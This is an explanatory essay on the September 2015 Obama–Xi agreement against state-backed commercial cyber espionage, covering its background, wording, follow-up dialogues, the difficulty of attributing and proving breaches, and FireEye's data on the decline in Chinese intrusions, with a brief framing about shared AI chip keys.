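# The 2015 US–China Cyber Espionage Agreement and What It Implies for Shared AI Chip Keys

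## What did the United States and China promise in September 2015, and what led to it?

In September 2015 US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that neither of their governments would hack into companies to steal trade secrets for the commercial benefit of other companies. Each government promised not to do something it could do in secret and profit from, so the agreement bears on whether the two rivals could also be trusted with shared keys to AI chips. These keys are secret numbers used to sign the firmware or operating licences that a chip will accept.

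### Two kinds of espionage

The agreement depends on a distinction that US officials had pressed for years, between national-security espionage and commercial cyber espionage. National-security espionage is spying for military, political or intelligence purposes, such as copying another government's personnel records. Commercial cyber espionage is hacking by or for a state to steal business secrets so that companies gain a competitive advantage. The two differ only in purpose, and an intruder may use the same tools for both.

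US officials treat national-security espionage as something all capable states do, and they held to that view even in one very damaging case. In June 2015 they disclosed an intrusion into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, and blamed it on China. The hackers stole data on 22 million people. According to Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, the administration deliberately kept the case separate from industrial spying, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, expressed something close to professional admiration for the hackers. When officials drew up sanctions against Chinese hacking that summer, they left out the OPM breach because they considered it traditional intelligence work, according to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015).

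The United States did not extend this tolerance to commercial espionage. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, argued in a speech that spying for the economic gain of businesses "undermines our long-term economic cooperation". *Xi’s First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016) describes the speech as a strong message to Beijing on the eve of Xi's arrival. The American reasoning is roughly that states will always spy on one another for their security, but a government that steals a design and gives it to a manufacturer is robbing a private firm to help that firm's competitor.

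The distinction also suits the United States. At the press conference after the summit, Obama said his government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain" (White House, *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015*, 2015). A ban on commercial espionage would therefore not require American agencies to stop anything they admitted doing, and would leave them free to collect everything else. Chinese leaders had not made the same distinction. Three days before the summit, Xi told an audience in Seattle that commercial theft and the hacking of government networks were both crimes, grouping together the two activities that the United States most wanted to separate.

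### Two and a half years of pressure

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant (2013) published a report on a threat group it called APT1. A threat group is a set of intrusions that analysts attribute to the same operators. Mandiant had observed APT1 break into 141 companies in 20 major industries since 2006, and it reported that the group had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data in total. It traced the activity to four large networks in Shanghai. Two of them serve the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is based.

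Mandiant was cautious in its attribution, the inference from technical traces to the people behind them. It called APT1 "likely government-sponsored" and said that Unit 61398 resembled it in mission, capabilities and resources. The firm relied on its own observations and open sources, without access to classified intelligence. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) also announced the release of 3,000 technical indicators of APT1's activity. Outsiders could now debate Chinese commercial hacking without relying on a government's claims.

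Obama took the matter up with Xi when they met at Sunnylands, an estate in California, in June 2013. The timing was poor. That same month newspapers began to publish the documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. A government whose own surveillance filled the front pages could hardly complain about hacking in general, which made the narrower complaint about commercial hacking all the more useful to it. In China the disclosures left a different lesson. The commentator Shen Yi, whose views the Council on Foreign Relations summarised in 2017, held that they had revealed how vulnerable China was through its reliance on American hardware and software. (Anyone proposing that Chinese operators accept chips under partly American keys will meet that argument again.)

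The two governments set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013, but it lasted only about a year. On May 19, 2014, a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five PLA officers for computer hacking and economic espionage against six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, described these as the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. John Carlin, the assistant attorney general for national security, said in the release that "cyber theft is real theft". The department even printed wanted posters, according to domain-b's *US justice department indicts Chinese military officers over economic espionage* (2014).

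Tandon (2014), in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*, reported that China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. The suspension included the working group. American prosecutors had now shown that they would name individual officers, and China had shown that it would respond by halting talks.

An indictment is of limited use against people who will never enter an American courtroom. On April 1, 2015, Obama signed Executive Order 13694, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (White House, 2015), which gave the government a broader tool. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a note from the research service of the US Congress, explains that the Treasury, after consulting the secretary of state and the attorney general, can freeze any property under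 US jurisdiction that belongs to a person or entity it finds responsible for, or complicit in, certain kinds of hacking, including significant theft of trade secrets for commercial or competitive advantage. Anyone the Treasury designates also loses the right to enter the country. The order can therefore affect large Chinese companies, which very often own property in America, even though an officer in Shanghai may own none.

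The threat became specific at the end of August, when the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing "unprecedented economic sanctions" against Chinese companies and individuals who had benefited from their government's theft of American trade secrets, but had not yet decided whether to impose them. The law professor Jack Goldsmith (2015) wrote in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft* that this public deliberation was harmful. Glaser and Vitello thought the leak was deliberate and timed to force action before Xi's state visit in late September. Rice was in Beijing around the same time and apparently warned her hosts that inaction would mar the summit.

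Xi responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, who ran the Communist Party commission that oversees China's police, courts and civilian security services. Meng was in Washington from September 9 to 12. According to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015), he met his host, Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson; FBI director James Comey; Rice; and officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. The talks ran through one night, and an unnamed official told the *Washington Post* that they had produced "substantial agreement". Fortune (2015) gave a less flattering account, in which officials had found no real common ground on sanctions and had simply decided to keep the issue from overshadowing the visit.

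Beijing's public statements changed within days. On September 15 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China would hold to account anyone who carried out cyber espionage from its territory. Around the same time, Chinese police reportedly arrested a handful of hackers. Accounts differ on who they were. Glaser and Vitello write that the Chinese government connected them to the OPM breach. Segal notes that Chinese media did not publicise the arrests, that the US government had not confirmed them, and that outside experts thought the men had supplied malware to the PLA but were not PLA operators. Obama still kept up the pressure, calling the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" on September 16.

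Segal concludes that the sanctions threat "seemed to have worked". This is a persuasive explanation of why China negotiated, since it did so soon after the threat and Xi had a prestigious state visit to protect. Whether the threat or the earlier indictments affected the hacking is a separate question. By mid-October, the Treasury had designated nobody under the order.

### The cybersecurity clauses

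The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the state visit, dated September 25, has four bullet points on cybersecurity.

The first commitment is that each government should respond in good time when the other asks for information or assistance about malicious cyber activity. When asked, each will help the other to investigate cybercrimes and gather electronic evidence, will act against malicious activity coming from its own territory, and will report back on the results. Cooperation has to be consistent with national law and relevant international obligations, and updates are due only "as appropriate", which gives a reluctant government grounds not to answer. Even so, this kind of cooperation was new in practice. Bruce McConnell observed in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* that neither side had so far had much success in getting help from the other.

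The next sentence, which made the headlines, is the 2015 pledge itself. The two countries agree that neither government will carry out or "knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the aim of giving "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Intellectual property here includes trade secrets and any other business information that a company keeps confidential. The wording limits the pledge in three ways. It binds governments, and covers private hackers only where a government knowingly supports them. It applies only to theft by computer, so it doesn't cover bribing an engineer to walk out with blueprints. And the theft must be intended to help companies compete, so the pledge does not cover national-security espionage, even when the victim is a private firm.

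The word "knowingly" addresses a concern Xi raised with Obama. By Obama's account, Xi told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every person on Chinese soil in a country of 1.3 billion. Obama accepted this, but said he could guarantee that the US government did not sponsor such activity and would act against it when it came to light. He hoped Xi would show him the same was true of China's government.

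The promise was odd in one respect, because neither government admitted to doing what it had promised not to do. Xi had told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview published on September 22, that the Chinese government did not engage in the theft of commercial secrets "in any form". McConnell concluded that the pledge restated what both governments already maintained, and that without work on compliance it would be window dressing. Rollins and colleagues saw more in it because China had, for what appeared to be the first time, accepted the American distinction between hacking for national security and hacking for commercial benefit.

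These readings are compatible, because the sentence concedes no past offence but singles out commercial theft in a way that Chinese leaders had avoided. It is harder to say how deeply they accepted the distinction between commercial theft and other hacking. At the press conference Xi, speaking through an interpreter, promised that the two governments would not engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", but left out the clause about commercial intent. A few minutes later he condemned the theft of commercial secrets together with "other kinds of hacking attacks". According to Glaser and Vitello, some Chinese analysts privately criticised him for accepting Obama's distinction at all.

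The governments committed themselves to less on international rules. They agreed to make a "common effort" to identify and promote norms of state behaviour in cyberspace, and to create a group of senior experts to discuss the subject. They also welcomed a July 2015 report by a United Nations group of governmental experts from 20 countries, who had agreed that international law applies in cyberspace and that states should not attack critical infrastructure in peacetime. McConnell ranked "welcome" above "note" but well below "endorse" in diplomatic language, and pointed out that the UN norms are not binding. Glaser and Vitello report that Obama and Xi also agreed not to target each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The fact sheet does not include that promise, and the closest it comes is welcoming the UN report.

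In the last bullet point, the two countries agreed to set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime that would meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. The secretary of homeland security and the attorney general would chair it for the United States, with the FBI and the intelligence agencies taking part. China would appoint an official of ministerial rank to lead its side, and the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Justice, the State Internet and Information Office and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) would attend. The MSS is China's civilian intelligence service, so the participants included one of the organisations capable of breaking the pledge.

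The fact sheet names no military body on the Chinese side, although the five men under indictment were all PLA officers and Mandiant's case had focused on a PLA unit. Rollins and colleagues mention that some observers worried the agreement might not reflect the PLA's intentions.

The dialogue also had a narrow task, which was to review "the timeliness and quality of responses" to requests for help, with a hotline for disputes over those requests. The text does not give it the job of judging whether either government had kept the pledge. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Johnson called the dialogue a means of ensuring that both commitments, including the pledge, "are upheld". This was an American hope that the agreed wording does not quite support.

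### Parallel statements and no treaty

A day later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own account, *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Item 48 matches the American cybersecurity text almost word for word, including the pledge, the MSS's place in the dialogue and the twice-yearly meetings. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015) explains that the two governments, which had issued no joint statement after such visits since 2011, negotiated identical bullet points on cybersecurity and economic relations and released them separately. On most other subjects the two lists differ, and the Chinese one includes friendly generalities about a "new model of major-country relationship" that the American one omits. Because the cybersecurity texts matched, there was no quarrel over translation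 or over which version counted, and neither government could later claim to have promised something else.

The Chinese list also contains a broader promise on intellectual property, which news coverage of the hacking pledge tends to overlook. In item 11(6) the two governments declare that states should neither carry out nor "knowingly support misappropriation of intellectual property" to give their companies an advantage. This passage omits the words "cyber-enabled", so it also covers theft by other means, such as bribing an engineer. It adds that neither states nor companies should use illegal methods to profit commercially from technology. A companion White House *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations contains identical sentences, so the Chinese side did not add them on its own. The promise is weaker than the hacking pledge, however, because the governments declared only what states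 in general *should* not do, whereas on hacking they agreed what they themselves *will* not do.

McConnell's phrase "parallel statements" describes the agreement's legal form well, since the presidents concluded no treaty. Nearly three weeks later, the law publication Conventus Law (2015) noted that no more detailed documents had followed the fact sheet. The text provides for no inspections, no exchange of data about each side's own hacking units, no neutral body to hear complaints and no penalty for a breach.

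Any pressure to keep the pledge came from outside the agreement. Obama told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions", and that he had warned Xi he would use sanctions and every other tool against cyber criminals "either retrospectively or prospectively". He added that the rules in this area were not well developed and that the two countries should start building an "enforceable and clear" architecture. The norm spread quickly. Britain reached a similar understanding with China that autumn, and in November the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, declared that no country should conduct or support such theft.

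### The dialogue's meetings, 2015 to 2017

The dialogue met four times in under two years. Its published summaries describe procedures, exercises and seminars, but none includes a finding on whether either government had kept the pledge.

Lynch and Johnson chaired the opening session in Washington on December 1, 2015 with Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) records that the two sides agreed on guidelines for requesting help and responding to requests, planned a joint tabletop exercise, and left the details of the hotline to the next meeting. The MSS, the Foreign Ministry, and the ministry responsible for industry and information technology attended, but the PLA was again missing from the list of delegations. Afterwards the state news agency Xinhua reported that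 the two sides had discussed the OPM breach and that investigation had shown it to be an ordinary criminal case with no state behind it. US officials did not comment on this claim, which is hard to reconcile with Clapper's salute.

The senior experts group on norms first met in May 2016. Mohammed and Blanchard (2016) of Reuters reported that defence ministry officials took part, which made it the only forum under the agreement known to include the military. The State Department expected the group to meet twice a year. When Obama and Xi met in Hangzhou that September, both sides reaffirmed the 2015 consensus and planned a second experts' meeting before the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Outcome List of the Meeting Between the Chinese and U.S. Presidents* (2016). The summary of the ministerial dialogue that December does not mention a second meeting.

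That ministerial dialogue had meanwhile reconvened in Beijing on June 14, 2016, with Suzanne Spaulding, an under secretary of homeland security, leading the American side in place of the two cabinet members (The Diplomat, 2016). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), the tabletop exercise had taken place in April. The delegations settled the hotline's scope and procedures, scheduled a test before September, and decided to exchange malware samples regularly. They also agreed to prioritize cooperation against the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. They gave the same priority to child pornography, terrorist use of the internet, email fraud and online gun sales, crimes on which the two police forces had every reason to agree.

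Lynch, Johnson and Guo met again in Washington on December 7, 2016, a month after Donald Trump's election. They welcomed the launch of the hotline, repeated the pledge and decided to keep updating a status report on cybercrime cases. CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016) reports that Guo credited the dialogue with "tangible results". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) shows that the two sides also recommended meeting once a year, rather than twice a year as the presidents had agreed.

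Under Trump, the dialogue got a new name and a wider agenda. He and Xi set up four dialogues at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017, including one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. It met on October 4, with Guo again chairing for China, and covered narcotics, fugitives and the repatriation of migrants as well as cybercrime. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, the two governments agreed to keep implementing the 2015 consensus, restated the pledge in full and declared that all the points agreed in the three earlier rounds "remain valid". They kept the hotline, but the points they listed no longer include the experts group on norms. Both sides said they intended to make enough progress to hold another dialogue in 2018.

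## Which acts counted as a breach, and how could one be proved?

No official body was assigned to rule on breaches, so anyone who accused either government of breaking the pledge had to argue from the pledge's wording and whatever evidence they could find.

An act breaches the one-sentence pledge only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have stolen business information by hacking, a government must have carried out or supported the theft, and that government must have intended to help companies compete. An accuser must establish all three. Even a ruinous theft by a military unit is not a breach if its purpose was military, and a theft that makes a Chinese manufacturer rich is not a breach if the hackers were private criminals whom no official helped.

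For some thefts, the type of data stolen could be good evidence of commercial intent. A rival's bid price, for example, has no obvious military use. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing held four days after the summit and published as *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2016), a senator described a company in an allied country that had bid for a contract while, he had heard, the Chinese held all its bid data. Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, confirmed that this kind of thing had been happening.

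Most cases are less clear, partly because the agreement doesn't define its key terms. Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack?* assumes that companies in Europe and Asia fall outside the agreement, but the agreement's wording mentions no nationality, so a literal reader could count theft from a German firm as a breach. The same commentary raises the possibility that Xi does not regard the PLA or the MSS as part of the "Chinese government". No clause rules out that reading, but few people would accept it, because a promise about hacking that exempts the army and the intelligence service is almost worthless.

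Goldsmith (2015), in *Correction/Update*, asked whether a government that knowingly tolerates private hackers is giving them "support". A day earlier, in Lawfare, he had assumed that it was not.

James Lewis, in CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*, was less troubled by the loose wording. He thought every serious agreement has some, and that the two governments would settle the boundaries in practice, as one acted and the other responded. That can work for conduct both sides can see, but much less well for the purpose behind it, which nobody observes directly.

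### Hard cases

The pledge allows the theft of federal personnel records, so the OPM breach, the most notorious Chinese intrusion of 2015, would not have broken it even if it had happened after the summit. The files were not business information, and whoever took them wanted to learn about government employees, not to give companies a commercial advantage. Clapper, speaking to a member of the House, called the breach a "passive intelligence collection activity, just as we do", according to Breaking Defense.

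A break-in without a theft also falls outside the pledge, at least as written. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the American security firm that by then owned Mandiant, describes three suspected China-based groups that entered the networks of four firms in April and May 2016. The firms made semiconductors or the chemical components used in them. FireEye saw no data leave. But one of the groups had targeted the computer of a key researcher at a chip firm in 2012, and other China-based groups had stolen data from chip firms as recently as July 2015. The intruders may have found nothing they wanted, copied files by a route FireEye could not see, or still been preparing to steal data. The evidence is not enough to determine whether they breached the pledge.

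FireEye's other evidence has the same gap. FireEye lists ten episodes on corporate networks between the autumn of 2015 and the middle of 2016, but it does not report seeing business files leave after the pledge in any of them. In two, the intruders had gathered files and were apparently about to send them out.

A different problem arises with navigational software, which has both military and commercial uses. By March 2016, a group had begun packing data about such software into archive files at an American high-tech corporation. Even if FireEye had seen the archives leave, it could not have told which use the thief intended. FireEye gives navigational technology as an example of data that "could equally serve military, security, and economic ends", and accepts that it cannot firmly classify such a theft without seeing who ends up using the data.

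Whether stealing aircraft engine designs is a breach also depends on who uses the designs. The pledge forbids state hackers from copying the plans of an airliner engine so that a Chinese manufacturer can build a competing one, but it allows them to copy the same plans for an air force laboratory, even though the victim loses the same secret. If investigators can trace the theft only as far as the hackers, they cannot determine whether it was a breach.

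Even senior American officials had trouble deciding whether stealing aircraft designs was a breach. At the Senate hearing, Joe Manchin, a Democrat, complained that China's J-31 fighter largely mirrored the American F-35. Clapper classed this as espionage and said that the United States, which was "not bad at it" either, should not throw stones from a glass house. John McCain, the committee's chairman, called that astounding. Later in the hearing, however, Clapper said the agreement covered thefts that gave an advantage to Chinese commercial concerns "or their defense industries". That phrase is not in the agreement. The better reading is that the agreement does not bar a state from stealing a weapon design to arm its own forces, even though the weapon's manufacturer will profit.

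A contractor might hack for the state by day and for his own profit by night. What he steals on orders is the government's act, and whether the pledge forbids it depends on the purpose of the order. The pledge covers his private thefts only if officials knowingly support them. If his handlers know about those thefts and let him keep the tools because he is useful to them, the text does not settle Goldsmith's question of whether tolerance counts as support. Judging the private thefts therefore requires evidence of what officials knew and did.

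Lewis describes something similar inside the PLA, where local units steal commercial secrets and sell them to Chinese companies for cash or favours. A government cannot disown a serving officer as easily as a contractor, but it can say that nobody in Beijing gave the order. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, told the senators that China had sometimes answered American complaints this way, saying that a hacker was in China but outside its control.

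Work thought the agreement supplied a reply, since China can hand over the information needed to prosecute a criminal hacker or deal with him itself. The commitment to cooperate on cybercrime may therefore cover some thefts that the pledge does not, and Just Security's *The US-China Cyber Agreement* predicted that Washington would treat a refusal to help as a violation in its own right. But Lewis reports that in 2013 China's Ministry of Public Security responded to only two of the FBI's eleven requests for help. Mattis (2015), in *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation*, added that neither that ministry nor the MSS has the authority to enter a PLA compound to investigate.

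### Is the distinction only an American one?

China's older objection was that commercial espionage is a category invented by Americans. Gary Brown and Christopher Yung, in The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1*, explain that China had previously treated anything that strengthened its economy as contributing to national security. Mattis calls the distinction between commercial and national security espionage "nearly unique" to the United States. He argues that China's vast system for gathering foreign scientific and industrial information exists to promote national development, and that Chinese officials do not see it as a service to particular companies.

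The objection has some force. The NSA has reportedly spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, Google, Microsoft, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. In China, it is also hard to separate a state-owned company's gain from the state's. By the summer of 2015, the United States had not persuaded much of the world to accept the rule. Brown and Yung note that it did not propose the rule to the UN expert group that reported that July, probably because it expected China and Russia to block it.

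The American reply, in Clapper's version quoted by Brown and Yung, is that the United States does not steal foreign companies' trade secrets for American companies, or give those American companies intelligence to "increase their bottom line". On this view, Petrobras is a fair target as long as no American oil company receives the information. Outsiders have to trust that none does, and American officials were not willing to trust China in the same way.

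China accepted the American wording, which covers advantages to "companies or commercial sectors". This leaves less room than Mattis suggests for justifying theft as national development. A theft intended to help the whole Chinese chip industry would be a breach even if it favoured no single company. The wording leaves open theft for national security, a term that the two governments understand very differently.

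### How investigators attribute an intrusion

Attribution usually starts with one victim. Investigators collect what the intruders left behind, such as malicious programs and the addresses of the servers they used, and compare it with earlier cases. When enough details match, they attribute the incidents to a single threat group. Only then can they say much about where the group is and whom it works for. FireEye writes that it never gets a "smoking gun" and relies on many pieces of evidence that build up over time, which it sorts into four kinds.

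One clue to who ran an operation is its scale and sophistication. Years of work against many targets take money and staff, so a long campaign suggests a state or a very well-funded criminal group, but it does not show which state.

Tools and methods are more useful for linking one intrusion to another. A program can link two intrusions if it is unusual, but not if anyone can download it. Even a perfect match shows only that the same people, or people who share tools, were in both networks.

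Intruders make mistakes that may reveal their location. Clues include the language settings in a malicious program, the file paths its author's computer left in the code, and the hours its operators work. An intruder could plant such clues to incriminate someone else. FireEye thinks human error often exposes these false trails. That is plausible, but investigators wouldn't know about the ones that fooled them.

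FireEye also infers motivation from the organisations a group targets, the data it looks for and the subjects of its phishing emails. This evidence bears most directly on the pledge's intent requirement. It is much more useful for establishing intent when the group is looking for a bid price than when it is looking for navigational software.

Clapper told the senators that attribution requires at least three judgements: where the intrusion came from, who was at the keyboard and who directed it. Even for the OPM breach, American intelligence was more confident in some of these judgements than in others. FireEye's evidence is strongest on where the intrusions came from. The firm had "strong indications" that the 72 groups it tracked were in China or served Chinese interests, but it questioned how consistently the government directed or supported them. The groups included soldiers, contractors,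 patriotic volunteers and criminals, whose interests sometimes overlapped.

McCain called it disingenuous to plead uncertainty when public reports had identified the PLA building from which the hackers worked. He had a point about the unit that Mandiant exposed in 2013, but knowing one unit's address does not show who was behind the next intrusion, let alone why.

Each link in the chain also adds doubt. If an analyst is 90% sure of each of five links, and the links are independent, she should be only about 59% sure that all five hold. Evidence for one link often supports another, so the figure may well be higher, but she can still be confident in the attribution and have a weak case for a breach.

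The public evidence was weakest on what happened to the data after it was stolen. *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (Schneier, 2016) quotes the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of February 2016, which reported that private experts had seen limited Chinese activity but had verified neither state sponsorship nor commercial use of the stolen data. Two months later, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Cyber Command* (2016), Rogers testified that China was still hacking American companies, and that the open question was whether it then shared the results with Chinese private industry. He added that the "jury is still out", according to *US military cyber head questions Beijing's spying activities* (2016).

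Answering Rogers's question requires looking inside the companies that might have received the data. Mattis concluded that verification would almost certainly mean breaking into Chinese corporate networks, or at least intercepting their communications. Beijing would then have to trust Washington not to pass what it found to American firms. So a serious American effort to check the pledge would look to China very much like a violation of it. Goldsmith, in *Thoughts on USG Candor to China on Cyber*, could think of no way for a state to show it was respecting limits on hacking except "allowing the adversary to live in one's networks".

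### Who holds the evidence

Security firms publish most of what outsiders know, and Brookings predicted that these firms would do most of the public verification while the administration kept fairly quiet. They see their own customers' networks. FireEye, for example, drew on its breach investigations, monitoring service and product data, and it acknowledged that its visibility might vary by region with its customer base.

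These firms also have products to sell. When the presidents announced the agreement, Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike wrote that the firm's products would give "visibility into whether China abides" by the commitment, as Just Security reports. Because firms that sell protection gain from news of an undiminished threat, FireEye's finding of a decline is somewhat more believable. However, FireEye partly credited the decline to the public exposure of Chinese hackers, such as in Mandiant's famous APT1 report.

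Intelligence agencies may know things that no firm can, such as who gave an order or who received the files. But Kohne, Kho and Turetsky (2015), in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, expected that Washington would sometimes withhold its proof because publishing it would compromise sensitive intelligence. Governments also choose who hears an accusation. Lewis writes that officials did not publicly blame China for the OPM theft but readily named it as the culprit in private briefings.

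Prosecutors publish more detail than anyone else, but they can charge only what they are prepared to prove in open court, and they never have to prove it if the defendant stays in China. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, did face an American court. The Justice Department charged him in 2014 over the theft of data on American military aircraft, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. John Carlin, the assistant attorney general, said the plea sent "a strong message". Prosecutors bring such cases partly to deter others, so the number of charges each year depends on policy as well as on the number of thefts.

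The remaining source of evidence is the victims, who have the logs and know best what the stolen files are worth. A company that admits to a breach may alarm its customers and shareholders, and one that sells in China may also fear retaliation. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019), a Congressional Research Service memo, quotes a 2012 finding by the US Trade Representative that foreign companies hesitated to challenge China's investment approvals in public because they feared retaliation. That finding concerns pressure to hand over technology, not hacking, but a hacked company with a factory in China has much the same reason to keep quiet. Rogers told the Senate that the Pentagon had changed its contracts to require defence companies to report intrusions.

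### What a count of intrusions can hide

Official figures might have corrected for some of these silences and interests, but Morrison told the Senate Finance Committee in 2019 that no official US statistics on such intrusions were public, and that this made it difficult to judge how well the agreement had worked. Outsiders mostly had counts published by security firms, which include only the intrusions those firms detect.

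A drop in detected intrusions could mean that hackers broke into fewer networks or that they got better at avoiding detection, and the count alone can't show which. Suppose that Chinese groups break into 200 corporate networks in one year and security firms detect 40% of the intrusions, or 80. If the groups break into another 200 the next year but use better tools, so that the firms detect only 20%, the count falls to 40. It would also fall to 40 if the groups cut back to 100 intrusions and the firms still detected 40% of them.

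Hackers do change their tools in this way. FireEye describes a group that used the same tools for five years until a report exposed one of them in late 2014. The group then apparently developed replacements, some with techniques to avoid detection. Another group seems to have stopped attacking organisations in the United States but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan, and a security firm with fewer customers in those countries would have seen less of its activity. Conversely, a firm that gains customers or improves its products will find more intrusions even if hackers attempt no more than before.

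Even a perfect count of intrusions would not show whether China was complying, because the pledge bans commercial theft for the state but not ordinary spying. Suppose that 50 of the 200 intrusions in the first year were such thefts and the other 150 were ordinary spying. If China dropped 100 of the spying operations and kept all the thefts, the total would halve even though every breach continued. The total would fall by only a quarter if China instead stopped all 50 thefts and kept spying, which would put it in full compliance.

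## Did Chinese commercial hacking fall, and did the agreement cause it?

Security firms and intelligence officials saw far less Chinese hacking of American organisations in 2016 than in 2013. Most of the fall came before Obama and Xi announced the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. It is harder to say whether the pledge helped keep hacking low afterwards.

### FireEye's numbers

Nearly all arguments about the decline start from *Redline Drawn*, a report FireEye published in June 2016. FireEye reviewed its records on 72 suspected China-based groups from February 2013 to May 2016 and found 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries, most often Britain and Japan. The count includes only networks that FireEye could see through its customers and investigations.

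FireEye's monthly chart counts the compromises that were active in each month, so one that lasted from January to June is counted in all six months. This is how the chart can pass 70 in a single month. If each compromise were counted only once, the 262 compromises over 40 months would average fewer than seven a month.

The active count therefore depends on how often hackers break in and how long they stay. If they enter ten networks a month and stay in each for six months, 60 compromises are active at any time. If companies learn to find and expel them within three months, the count halves to 30, even though the hackers break in as often as before. FireEye does not list better defence among its explanations for the decline, but its chart cannot rule it out.

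FireEye published the monthly values only as a chart, so the available figures come from its staff or from people who estimated them by eye. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* gives 60 for the first month. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) puts the peak in September 2013, while FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* reports a similar level in April 2014. Most of the later values are estimates from *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant.

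| Month | Active compromises | Figure from | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | The Christian Science Monitor | Month of Mandiant's APT1 report |
| September 2013 | just over 70 | MIT Technology Review | Three months after the Sunnylands meeting |
| April 2014 | more than 70 | FCW | Month before the PLA indictments |
| December 2014 | about 35 | Chua | Seven months after the indictments |
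| August 2015 | about 15 | Chua | Sanctions threat becomes public |
| September 2015 | about 10 | Chua | Month of the pledge |
| May 2016 | about 3 | Chua | Eight months after the pledge |

FireEye says the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The count dropped again in the run-up to Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) calls it the most dramatic drop. In the table, about nine-tenths of the fall from the peak had happened by the month of the pledge.

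The last few points on the chart are probably too low, because FireEye could count only the compromises it knew about when it published. A company hacked in March 2016 might not have noticed until the autumn. This weakens the evidence for the months after the pledge, but it barely affects the evidence for the 2014 fall, because victims had had more than a year to discover that year's intrusions.

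The hacking did not stop either. FireEye saw 13 groups enter corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. By comparison, FCW reported that FireEye's researchers had tracked 60 to 70 groups in 2013. The victims of the later intrusions included an American aerospace company and a healthcare organisation. At least two of the US firms breached in 2016 held government contracts. FireEye analyst Laura Galante told Reuters that the intruders might have been trying to reach government or military information, and the pledge allows spying for that purpose.

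FireEye's chart also mixes companies with public bodies, so anyone who uses it to measure commercial theft has to assume that such theft fell along with the rest.

### Reports that pointed the other way

On October 19, 2015, less than four weeks after the summit, the security firm CrowdStrike announced that hackers it associated with the Chinese government were still trying to hack American companies. "We've seen no change in behavior," its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said, according to PBS. Menn (2015), in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*, reported that CrowdStrike's software had detected and blocked attacks on five technology and two pharmaceutical companies. The first came on September 26, the day after the pledge. CrowdStrike argued that hackers would target such firms mainly for their trade secrets.

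Critics disputed the inference that the intrusions had a commercial motive. emptywheel's *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof* (2015) counted 11 attempts in CrowdStrike's timeline and pointed out that the State Department had once listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure. A foreign government could therefore have security reasons to be interested in them too. Carr's *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking* (2015) suggested that the Chinese government might well be keeping its word.

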